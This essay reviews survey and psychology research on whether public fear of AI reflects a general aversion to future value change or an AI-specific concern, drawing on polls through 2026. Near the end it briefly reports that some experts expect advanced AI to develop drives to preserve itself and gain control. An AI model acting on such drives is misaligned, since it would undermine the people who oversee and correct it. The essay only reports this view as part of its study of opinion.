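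These examples show that people can fear machine successors without any test results, as some people today probably do, but they don't show that the fear is false. Butler gave no date, and the failure of machines to overtake people in the age of steam doesn't refute a prediction that they will do so "in time." We would also expect an early thinker to notice a real long-term danger before anyone could measure it. Researchers can now examine actual systems, so people who fear AI no longer have to rely on Butler's kind of reasoning.

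The AI alarm is also unusual because some of the people building the technology share it. Radio companies did not warn parents about radio. Chisso hid what it knew, and the American beryllium industry hired public relations firms to cast doubt on evidence that its metal was destroying workers' lungs. But Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that industry leaders "owe it to humanity to try" to slow down. Hammer finds it strange that businessmen would encourage a panic about their own product.

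Pitcher suspects that they do it for publicity, and that frightening stories attract investors. This is more plausible for AI than for lead. Nobody would have bought more petrol on hearing that it damaged the brain, but a claim that AI could overpower humanity implies that it is extremely capable. Hammer suspects that Elon Musk wants to burden his competitors with regulation. We should therefore give more weight to warnings that go against the speaker's interests. An executive may gain from saying that his product is dangerously powerful, but an engineer who gives up her salary to say the same thing usually does not.

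People who build new technologies have been both right and wrong about their dangers before. In June 1945 a group of physicists working on the atomic bomb told the American government that using it would start an arms race, and one did follow. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, then relaxed the rules as the accidents they feared did not happen. It is hard to say whether this was a false alarm or a precaution that worked. But the biologists had invented the technique and wanted to go on using it, so they were not expressing a fear of change itself.

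One of Hanson's readers similarly wrote that he and many of his friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could end the human race, as humans have ended other species. Enthusiasts like him do not fit the usual picture of people in a technology panic. They may still be wrong about AI, but a general dislike of new things would be a poor explanation of why.

### How much an alarm tells us

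Suppose that 5 percent of major new technologies do grave harm. Suppose also that 90 percent of the harmful ones cause public alarm, but so do 60 percent of the harmless ones, because people are easily alarmed. These figures are purely illustrative. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are harmful, and 45 of those cause alarm. The other 950 are harmless, and 570 of those cause alarm too. So 615 technologies cause alarm and 45 of them are harmful:

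probability of grave harm, given alarm = 45 ÷ 615 = about 7 percent

The alarm has raised the probability of harm only from 5 percent to about 7. That increase is too small to support the argument "people are frightened, so it must be dangerous", but it also gives no support to "people always panic, so it must be safe", because the probability has not fallen. On these figures, a lack of alarm would be stronger evidence, since only 5 of the 385 technologies that worried nobody are harmful, about 1 percent.

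As with a poll of public fear, the result depends on how much more often harmful technologies cause alarm than harmless ones do, and here the ratio is only 90 to 60, or 1.5. A rarer kind of alarm could be much stronger evidence. If the builders of a technology warned against it, even though doing so hurt their own interests, in 30 percent of harmful cases and 5 percent of harmless ones, such warnings would come from 15 harmful technologies and about 48 harmless ones. A warning of this kind would raise the probability of grave harm from 5 percent to about 24 percent.

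Nobody has measured these rates for AI or for anything like it, and people who start with different estimates of the danger will end with different ones. A person who thought AI had a 30 percent chance of causing grave harm would move to about 39 percent on learning that the public was alarmed. Someone who began at 1 percent would move to about 1.5 percent, so the two would still disagree widely about the danger.

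## How people judge value change when AI is not involved

If fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, people should dislike value change even when AI is not involved. Psychologists have rarely measured that dislike directly. Instead, they have asked people whether morality is declining, whether children are getting worse, how much they expect to change themselves, and what they think the public will believe in twenty years. The answers are hard to reconcile, because most people think others behave worse than they used to, yet most also expect future people to come to share their opinions.

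### The belief that morality is declining

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collects 177 questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said it had got worse, and people were about as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Between 1996 and 2007, 58 similar questions were put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries, and a majority reported decline on 86 percent of those questions.

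The two psychologists asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. In one study, 387 participants gave people in 2021 an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and 5.13 for the year the participant was born. Their ratings for 20 and 40 years before their birth were no higher, at 5.14 and 5.05, so they thought the decline had begun at about the time they were born, whenever that was. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, but conservatives saw a larger one.

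In a study of 283 Americans, participants judged people they knew less harshly than people in general. They rated the younger people of 2020 as 0.44 points below the older people of 2005, but the gap was 0.23 points when they considered only people from their own lives. They also thought that the individuals they had known throughout that period had improved.

Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that moral decline is an illusion. They found 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters asked repeatedly between 1965 and 2020, such as whether people had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Almost 4.5 million people answered, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in their answers. In economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation has risen by 10 percentage points since 1956, according to Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline*.

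The two psychologists explain the illusion by two biases. People notice and hear about bad behaviour more than good, which makes the present look bad. The past looks good because bad memories fade faster than good ones. If this is right, people should perceive less decline, or none, among those they know well and in the years before they were born, and they did. The psychologists accept that there may be other causes too.

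Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, doubts both the data and the conclusion. Most of the questions about behaviour cover only 2000 to 2015. He also suspects that the phrase "less than 0.3 percent of the variation" makes real changes sound small. The share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45 percent to about 30 percent over some 50 years, yet the year explains only 0.8 percent of the variation in their answers. The arithmetic supports him, because yes-or-no answers differ so much within any one year that a steady 15-point fall would explain only about that much. On a question like that, 0.3 percent would still be consistent with a change of about nine points.

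His more relevant objection is that he could find no measure of behaviour in the study that concerned sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism, religion or respect for elders. An American born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. She has since seen church membership fall from 75 to 50 percent and premarital sex rise from 20 to 75 percent, so by her standards morals really have declined. Alexander suggests that each generation learns the morality of its childhood and then watches society stop trying to live up to it.

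When Mastroianni and Gilbert gathered polls on moral change, they left out topics such as churchgoing because people disagree about whether these are moral questions. That suited their purpose, but it removed many of the changes that would bother someone who dislikes value change. They mostly documented a belief that people no longer live up to standards that nearly everyone shares. On a few questions where values had clearly shifted, many participants saw improvement: 59 percent said that people now treat African Americans better, and 50 percent said the same about gay people. Someone who disliked all value change would not call these changes improvements.

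### Children who lack what adults prize

Adults complained about the young long before polls existed. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) studied which adults make which complaints. In a sample of 1,824 Americans, participants on average thought that children respect their elders less than children used to, and more authoritarian participants tended to think so more strongly. In a sample of 1,500, well-read people were especially likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading. In a sample of 134, participants on average saw no decline in children's intelligence, but those with larger vocabularies were more inclined to see one. These correlations were modest, between about 0.17 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

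The complaints were also specific. Authoritarian participants were no more likely than others to think that children were getting less intelligent, and conservatives were no more likely than liberals to think that children had stopped enjoying books. People seem to find children lacking in whatever they value in themselves. If they had a general dislike of how the young turn out, it should have shown up in all the complaints.

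Protzko and Schooler think memory is partly responsible. Adults who now like reading assume that they and their friends liked it as children, so today's children seem worse by comparison. To test this, the researchers gave another 1,500 adults a quiz on authors' names, then told them at random that they had scored in the top or bottom 15 percent of the population. People told they had scored low remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this change in memory led them to judge today's children less harshly. This effect was tiny, and the false scores made no other detectable difference.

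The follow-up provides weaker support than the original study. In *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (2022), Protzko and Schooler asked 1,264 adults about ten traits, and older participants clearly judged today's children more harshly on nine of them. But self-sufficient adults were no more likely than others to find children lacking in self-sufficiency. Adults who did not feel entitled were slightly more likely to think that children are becoming entitled, with a link of about 0.06. Age therefore seems to predict these judgments more reliably than an adult's own traits do. A single survey can't show whether people grow harsher as they age or whether those born earlier were always harsher.

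Some of what sounds like disapproval of young people is worry on their behalf. In interviews for *Adolescence then and now* (2025), older adults said that parents are too busy and that screens leave adolescents with less physical contact. They were more afraid for the young than of them, and this fear has little in common with the fear that successors will want the wrong things.

### Expecting the future to agree

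Most people expect future people to move toward their views, whereas someone with a settled fear of value drift should expect the opposite. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans about nine topics, from abortion and climate change to basketball and soft drinks. Depending on the topic, 64 to 91 percent predicted that their own opinion would become more popular, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

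On abortion, the pattern was stronger among people who wanted easier access than among those who wanted access to be harder. Of those who wanted easier access, 91 percent expected more Americans to want the same in 20 years. Of those who wanted access to be harder, 47 percent expected opinion to move towards easier access, away from their own values. These people may be the most likely to feel a general aversion to value change, and an average over all participants would hide them.

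People expected opinion to move toward their own view even when money was at stake. In December 2016 or soon after, Rogers and colleagues asked 602 workers on an online platform to predict Donald Trump's support among their fellow workers. His supporters thought it was 49 percent and would reach 57 percent within a year, while his opponents thought it was 37 percent and would fall to 29 percent. Participants also bet on his future popularity, and their bets showed the same difference between the two camps.

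The researchers asked 824 people in four countries outside America whether most of their fellow citizens would be on the left, on the right or in the middle in 20 years. Sixty-two percent predicted that most would share their own position, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. The share ranged from 45 percent in the Netherlands, which could not be distinguished from chance, to 73 percent in Japan.

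Rogers and colleagues suggest that people regard their own opinions as simply correct, and so expect others to eventually agree. In one experiment, some participants wrote about why a sensible person might prefer their own type of phone, which made the preference seem more objective. Of this group, 85 percent expected their type to become more popular than the rival, compared with 70 percent of those who wrote in favour of the rival. If people think about morality in the same way, they expect argument and evidence to lead others to share their values. Many people may never have considered value drift, which is a different kind of change.

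People also expect their own values to stay much as they are. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some participants then rated the values again as they expected to in ten years, and others as they would have ten years earlier. They compared predictions at each age with the memories of people ten years older. Thirty-year-olds, for instance, predicted less change by 40 than 40-year-olds remembered since 30. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

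In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objected that the researchers relied on memories of change instead of measuring it. The researchers had a partial answer for personality. A separate survey had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart, and the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In the main study, the agreement between people's present personality and the one they remembered was 0.51, so people remembered about the right amount of change. The agreement between their present personality and the one they predicted was 0.65, so they expected too little change. The researchers offered no such check for values.

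Later work on personality also finds that people expect too much stability. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly everything else on a list that included health and income. In records of 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as those other things, and often more. This study did not test values either. Some of the supposed illusion may also be accurate prediction. The young adults in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) expected to stay about as open to new experience as they were, and on average adults' openness does stay about the same until old age.

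People don't think their values are fixed, either. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 934 people in four studies what had mattered to them in the past, what mattered now and what would matter in future. Participants reported change. Students in the first study expected equality and helpfulness, as well as wealth and power, to matter more to them later, although people who come to care more about one of these pairs usually care less about the other. The students expected to gain values without giving any up, which is a much more comfortable kind of change than the kind Hanson predicts.

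### Why a vivid future might alarm people

The beliefs that people are getting worse and that they will come to agree with you don't quite contradict each other. The polls on moral decline are mainly about conduct, while the studies of the future are mainly about opinions. A man could believe that strangers have become ruder and still expect them to come to share his views on climate change. None of these studies put both questions to the same people, so we don't know how many hold both beliefs or whether it bothers them.

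Still, the combination suggests that most people have no settled fear of future values. They regret a decline since their youth, but they imagine future people much like themselves. This fits what Hanson has seen in four decades among futurists and their audiences. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he says that most people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, and then they quickly become very uncomfortable. His example is his book *The Age of Em*, about a world run by computer emulations of human brains. Many people also tell him that the future couldn't change as much as the past has, which is close to what people in the study by Quoidbach and colleagues believed about themselves.

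Hanson's observation is plausible but hard to interpret. His audiences chose to come, and he kept no count of their reactions. The world in his book also differs from ours in many ways besides its values. A listener might recoil from copied minds who work almost all the time for very little pay, but be untroubled by what those minds believe about marriage. To separate these reactions, a researcher would have to describe a future to different groups, vaguely to some and in detail to others, and keep everything about that future the same except what its people care about.

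*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) is the closest work. In eight studies with 595 participants in all, people imagined their society in 2050 if action had limited climate change, abortion laws had been relaxed, marijuana was legal, or a religious group had gained power. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, wealth, technology, and people's character and values. They also reported their current attitudes, such as whether they would vote for a Muslim politician. Those attitudes were consistently related only to how warm and moral participants expected future people to be, which the researchers call benevolence.

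That result fits poorly with the idea that people mainly dislike value change. Hanson discussed it in his blog post *What About The Future Matters?*, which quotes the paper's results for values. Participants' attitudes had little to do with whether they expected future people to care more about ambition, pleasure or freedom. Changes in respect for tradition, or in concern for equality and honesty, were related to attitudes in only half the studies, and those links disappeared once the researchers controlled for other values. Even reductions in crime and poverty made no difference beyond what benevolence explained. Hanson thought it "pretty sad" that people cared so little about anything else, though he wasn't happy with the statistics.

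His doubts seem fair. The eight studies averaged about 74 participants each, so a correlation weaker than about 0.23 would usually not be statistically significant. People's attitudes may also have shaped their expectations. For example, someone who dislikes Muslims will readily imagine that a society with more Muslim influence would be colder. And 2050 was less than 40 years away, with humans still in charge, so nobody had to imagine anything like the world in Hanson's book.

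But if the result holds for stranger futures, it suggests another reason why people might fear AI more than their own descendants. They may judge all successors by the same standard, kindness and honesty, but expect AIs to do worse. Evidence that AI systems were trustworthy might calm people who feared AI for this reason, even if the systems cared about odd things.

Researchers have only recently begun to study how people imagine future societies. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Greens or space invaders*, argue that the content of an imagined ideal society probably affects how much it motivates people to act. Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) examine how people's ideas about their group's future affect their relations with other groups. The editorial *No time like the future?*, which introduces a special issue on the subject, concedes that social psychology has not yet made its own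 contribution to understanding the future.

### Manners, status, religion and values

Not all of the grandmother's complaints about her grandchildren are about values. When they answer back, they may agree with her that rudeness is wrong and be rude anyway, which is a lapse in manners. If old people no longer get the deference she gave her own grandparents, she has lost status, and she could resent that even if she thought the new arrangement fairer. An older participant who complained in the survey on respect for elders might have had any of these complaints in mind.

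Religion is more complicated because she could object for two reasons. If she believes that leaving the church endangers her grandchildren's souls, she disagrees with them about what is true, and she fears for them much as she would if they refused to see a doctor. But she might also love the church for its hymns and its place in the village, and be sorry that her grandchildren don't, in which case she does mind that they value different things.

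In a clean test, participants would judge future people who are kind, honest, healthy and respectful to the old, but who care about different things from us. Anyone who still objected would be showing a general aversion to value change. The results of Bain and colleagues suggest that most people would not object much, because the values participants expected future people to hold added little information once the researchers knew how warm and moral participants expected those people to be.

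So the general aversion may be weaker than the polls on moral decline suggest. In 2015, according to Mastroianni and Gilbert, 76 percent of Americans agreed that addressing the country's moral breakdown should be a high priority for the government. But "moral breakdown" could mean crime, lying or falling church attendance, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. A reasonable reading is that many people believe in moral decline, fewer object to changed values as such, and the rest might come to object if someone made the change vivid. The evidence for that last part is mostly Hanson's impressions.

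People may also feel calm because they expect to win. Shortly before the 2014 election for governor of Florida, Rogers and colleagues helped send fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses. Half the emails reported a poll with the Democrat ahead, and half reported one with him behind. The emails showing him behind brought in 196 donations, compared with 145 for those showing him ahead. A coming election is very different from slow change in a civilisation's values, but if confidence has a similar effect there, people who expect the future to share their values will do little to protect them. Such people could be strongly averse to value change, but no ordinary survey would reveal it.

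### Attachment without bias

Someone who does mind changed values isn't necessarily making a mistake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a socialist, defended a kind of conservatism in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing beyond the amount of value it contains. Someone who cared only about total value would knock down a fine old building whenever a slightly better one could replace it. Most of us would be sorry to lose the old building, and Cohen thought we would be right. He also thought it reasonable to treasure a thing because of our own history with it, such as a worn-out chair that nobody else would want.

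If this applies to ways of life, the grandmother has a reason to regret the end of her church even if whatever replaces it is just as good. Her regret would show partiality, but not an error about the facts. But a large enough improvement can outweigh Cohen's reason, and he did not extend it to injustice, so it doesn't support an Athenian who wanted to keep slavery. It also gives little support to anyone who wants to stop all change, because the young may be building things that will deserve the same loyalty.

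In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live out their normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile and the last people are growing old. Nobody dies early in the second case, but he still expects that many activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to begin a 50-year project. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value now depends on our confidence that other people will live after us.

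He connects this with what it means to value something. Someone who values a language or a musical tradition normally wants it to last, and would find it strange to say that she loved it but didn't care whether it died with her. On this view, some resistance to value drift comes with having values at all. Hanson could agree and still ask, as he did about hip hop, how much has to last. The infertile world shows that having no successors would trouble us, but not how much like us they must be.

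## Surveys: does fear of AI go with other fears?

If fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, it should be strongest in people who dislike change, and people who fear AI should also fear gene editing, brain implants and anything else that could make our descendants strange. Surveys can test this because the same people answer many questions. The results so far are mixed. Americans who worry about AI do tend to worry about other new technologies, but the correlation is weak, and the groups that worry most about AI often aren't those that usually resist social change.

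### Telling two fears apart

Psychologists usually measure a fear by asking people how much they agree with each of several statements about it and averaging the answers into a score. They then use factor analysis to find which statements belong together. Suppose a questionnaire has five statements about machines taking control and five about grandchildren with strange values. If people who agree with one statement about machines usually agree with the other four, but are no more likely than anyone else to agree with those about grandchildren, the analysis will show two factors, meaning that the survey measured two separate fears. If agreement with all ten rises and falls together, there will be only one factor.

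Most real results lie in between, so researchers also look at the correlation between the two scores. Careless answers and badly worded questions make a correlation look weaker than it is. A scale's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people instead of noise of this kind. As an illustration, say that scores for fear of AI and for aversion to value change have a correlation of 0.45, and that the two scales have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Then

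true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(product of the reliabilities) = 0.45 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.70) = about 0.60

Squaring this correlation gives the share of variation the two fears have in common, 36 percent. The other 64 percent of the variation in fear of AI would be unrelated to how much people dislike value change.

Two scales have discriminant validity if they measure different things. The Fornell-Larcker test requires each fear to explain more of the variation in its own statements than it shares with the other fear. The HTMT test divides the average correlation between statements from different scales by the average correlation between statements from the same scale, and the scales pass if the result is below 0.85. If statements correlate at 0.3 across the scales and at 0.6 within them, the ratio is 0.5, which passes easily. Two fears that shared half their variation could pass both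 tests, so a pass shows only that the fears are not identical.

Correlations also show only whether people who are more afraid of one thing tend to be more afraid of another, not how afraid they are of either. If five people rated their fear of human descendants with changed values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and their fear of AI at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation would be perfect. Yet each person would fear AI four points more, and those four points would be AI-specific fear. Even a very strong correlation would not prove that most fear of AI is fear of the future.

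### A general wariness of technology

Tingting He (2025), in *It's not the AI, it's us*, reanalysed a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Pew asked them how excited or concerned they would be if AI did six kinds of work, and if new techniques changed human abilities in six ways. A clustering program grouped people with similar answers, producing 2,951 "Skeptics", 4,336 "Cautious" and 2,639 "Optimists".

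The Skeptics were the most concerned about both AI and human enhancement, and the Optimists were the least concerned about both. If the two concerns had been unrelated, the program would probably have found a group that was high on one and low on the other. The three groups then came out in the same order, without exception, on six particular technologies and on general views of technology and science. But they differed far more about some things than about others. The paper's test statistics imply these figures:

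| Opinion about | Share of the differences between people that group membership explains |
|---|---|
| AI in general | 29% |
| Driverless cars | 19% |
| Robotic exoskeletons | 17% |
| Brain chips | 16% |
| Gene editing | 13% |
| Technology in general | 11% |
| Science in general | 8% |
| Software that looks for false information on social media | 6% |
| Facial recognition | 2% |

The paper seems to go too far in concluding that people's attitudes reflect lasting dispositions more than the features of each technology. Group membership explains at most a fifth of the differences in attitudes toward any of the six technologies, and a single survey can't show that a disposition lasts. Opinion on facial recognition is almost unrelated to group membership, perhaps because it depends more on what people think of the police. The analysis also did not weight the answers to match the American population.

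The groups' differences across technologies also fit poorly with Hanson's view. If people feared AI because they feared strange descendants, the groups should differ most about gene editing and brain chips, which could change what people are. Instead, they differ more about driverless cars, which hardly anyone expects to change their grandchildren's morals. Part of the reason is that driverless cars use AI, and the clustering used answers about AI. Still, the pattern looks more like general caution about new machines than aversion to value change.

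Later work also finds a link with general caution. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. People's concern about AI was related to their trust in science, experience with ChatGPT, and support for the precautionary principle, the rule that nobody should go ahead with something new until they are reasonably convinced it is safe. They also cite a 2023 study in which "techno-skepticism" strongly predicted people's support for uses of AI. The measure of techno-skepticism included the statement "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", which is close to a dislike of change, but also the complaint that new technologies are more about profit than about improving lives. Someone who distrusts companies could agree with that complaint and still be content with the future her grandchildren want.

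People may also differ in how readily they believe in catastrophe of any kind. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) introduced a questionnaire on how people think the world will end: how soon, whether humans or a god will cause it, how much they can influence it, and whether it will be good. After completing it, 1,409 Americans of varied religions each judged one randomly assigned kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end was near rated their assigned risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. People who expected a god to end the world were less willing to support such measures. These links remained after the researchers controlled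 for neuroticism, conservatism and belief in conspiracies.

So a sense of approaching doom seems to go with alarm about particular dangers. But each participant judged only one kind of risk, so the study can't show whether people who fear AI also fear pandemics. Petrova gives the results for all five kinds of risk together, and according to the German broadcaster DW, the technological category combined AI with disinformation. The alarm could also cause the sense of doom, because a person who is terrified of AI has a reason to think the end is near.

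About a third of the participants expected the world to end within their lifetime. But *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys in which the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent. Many people who expect the end of the world are probably thinking of something other than extinction, such as divine judgment. Participants in the second survey ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight public concerns, just below law and order. Among their strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad were that all human progress would be lost and that we would fail in our duty to future generations. People who give these reasons want to have successors, which is different from fearing what those successors will be like.

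### Fears that come apart

In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) found more separation between fears. The researchers, from Sakarya University in Turkey, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024, using 63 statements taken from earlier questionnaires. Factor analysis sorted the statements into nine scales, including one for fear of a machine revolt (e.g. "AI may one day act against human control") and one for technophobia (e.g. "I avoid new technologies whenever possible"). All nine scales passed both tests of discriminant validity, which check whether scales measure different things.

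The correction for reliability gives a better idea of how much some of these attitudes overlap:

| Pair of attitudes | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General anxiety about AI, and a sense that people overlook its effects on society | 0.60 | 0.64 | 41% |
| General anxiety about AI, and suspicion that others use it to spy or control | 0.46 | 0.51 | 26% |
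| Fear of a machine revolt, and fear of losing jobs to AI | 0.42 | 0.47 | 22% |
| Suspicion that others use AI to spy or control, and technophobia | 0.37 | 0.42 | 17% |

The study's list of stronger correlations does not include the one between fear of revolt and technophobia, which matters most here. The weakest correlation listed is 0.36, so this one is probably lower. People who refuse to buy a smartphone don't seem especially likely to expect machines to rebel, and many people who expect a rebellion probably own the latest phone.

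Experience with AI may increase fear of revolt and reduce technophobia. People who had used AI for six years or more scored 0.6 points higher on fear of revolt, on a five-point scale, than people who had used it for a year or less. The long-term users also scored lower on technophobia than some of the newer ones. We would expect this pattern if fear of revolt came from knowing about AI and technophobia came from unfamiliarity. But only 55 people had used AI for that long, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so a larger study would need to test whether the pattern is real.

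The age groups did not differ significantly on any of the nine scales. In a separate analysis that controlled for sex, marital status, employment and AI use, younger people were slightly more anxious about AI. Neither result matches the pattern for complaints about the young, which get harsher with age.

The study's participants came from mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so they do not represent any country. General anxiety about AI also had a correlation of 0.61 with wanting to learn about AI, which is surprising for a measure of fear. The anxiety scale may measure interest as well as worry, or some people may tend to agree with whatever statement they read. If so, the true overlaps between the fears are smaller than those in the table.

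A much smaller study, *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. People who feared it more tended to have less positive attitudes to AI (a correlation of -0.30). After correction, fear and attitudes share only about 10 percent of their variation, so many people must like AI as it is now but fear what it might become.

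This fear did not correlate significantly with age (0.14), political orientation (0.11) or religiosity (0.15). A general aversion to value change should be stronger in older, more religious and more conservative people, but these results are only weak evidence that the fear doesn't come from such an aversion. With 159 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be significant, so Coelho and colleagues could easily have missed a weak link. More religious people did expect worse consequences from the singularity (0.21).

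Personality studies suggest that some of the worry about AI comes from distrust. As Coelho and colleagues summarise earlier work, people who are agreeable, trusting or introverted tend to have more positive attitudes to AI, while people who distrust corporations or believe in conspiracies have more negative ones. None of these traits is a dislike of change. A trusting person may assume that the companies building AI mean well and know what they are doing. If distrust of these companies explains much of the fear, people are more afraid of the owners of AI than of AI itself or the future.

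### Who worries in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

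*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 percent expecting a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. Similarly, people think morals have declined less among the people they know than among people in general.

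People's specific worries about AI are mostly practical. In the same survey, 71 percent thought that AI would make their personal information less secure. In a Pew survey from June, 60 percent were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Seven in ten people in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Jobs are a common worry elsewhere too, according to a Pew survey of 37 countries (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People would still fear for their jobs or medical records if AI never changed anyone's values. But these surveys only measure the worries that pollsters chose to ask about.

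Political differences are a better test of Hanson's idea. Conservatives see more moral decline than liberals do, so if fear of AI has the same source, it should be stronger among them. But in the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought that AI was developing too fast. A Fox News poll from December 2025 also found liberals more supportive than conservatives of slowing AI development. The gap was much smaller in a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, where 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly.

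Party loyalty probably explains some of this. President Trump has opposed slowing down AI, so Republicans may now hear that as a Democratic idea. Earlier research cited by Palm and colleagues found in 2021 that conservatives were the ones who distrusted AI. If the political pattern can change in five years, it can't depend much on a deep disposition to accept or resist change. The 2026 figures alone also don't refute Hanson, because party cues may be hiding conservative unease that was easier to see in 2021.

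Younger adults also tend to worry more about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. The Fox News poll found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. This is the opposite of the grandmother's complaint, in which the older person is the one who worries. Young people have careers to lose and will live with the consequences for longest, so their greater worry makes sense if the fear is about real harms to themselves. But the age gap depends on the question. YouGov found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults.

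### A jump and a plateau

Pew has asked Americans nearly every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results:

| Feeling about AI | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
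| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous. Temperaments don't change that fast, so some event must have caused it. Hanson would say that chatbots gave people a vivid picture of a strange future. His critics can say that people learned something new about what AI could do and reasonably became more worried.

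The critics have a harder time explaining why concern stayed within two points of its 2023 level over the next three years. AI systems improved enormously in that time, so if public concern followed the evidence closely, it should have kept rising, or fallen if people found the systems safer than they expected. The flat trend fits better with a fear set off by vividness. But the survey question doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The average also hides some change, since concern among young adults has kept rising.

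So far, Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as more of them have used it. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, but the share mainly concerned about AI was 52 percent in both years. Earlier media research found that people worry less about technologies they have used themselves, so novelty can't be the only reason people fear AI. However, people can get used to chatbots without getting used to the idea of machines that run the economy.

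The Pew question in the table is only about AI, so it can't show whether the 2023 jump in concern was specific to AI. For that, we would need answers to the same question about other technologies in the same years. If concern about gene editing and brain chips had also jumped, that would suggest a general rise in unease about the future; otherwise, the rise would look specific to AI. The 2021 survey that Tingting He reanalysed would make a good baseline because it covered AI, gene editing, brain chips and driverless cars, and Pew could repeat it with the same wording.

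### What worried experts believe

Most AI experts chose to work on new technology and presumably like it, so if they worry about AI, the explanation must be something other than discomfort with anything new. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 researchers and engineers and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool that people can control and can switch off if it misbehaves, and its catastrophic risks are overstated. In the other, an advanced AI is an agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and it will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

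These disagreements are about how AI works, so they fit a fear specific to AI better than a difference in how much people like strange futures. The least worried experts also knew the least about ideas like instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Sixty-three percent of all the experts knew this idea only by name or not at all. The most worried experts were slightly less familiar with some standard machine learning tools.

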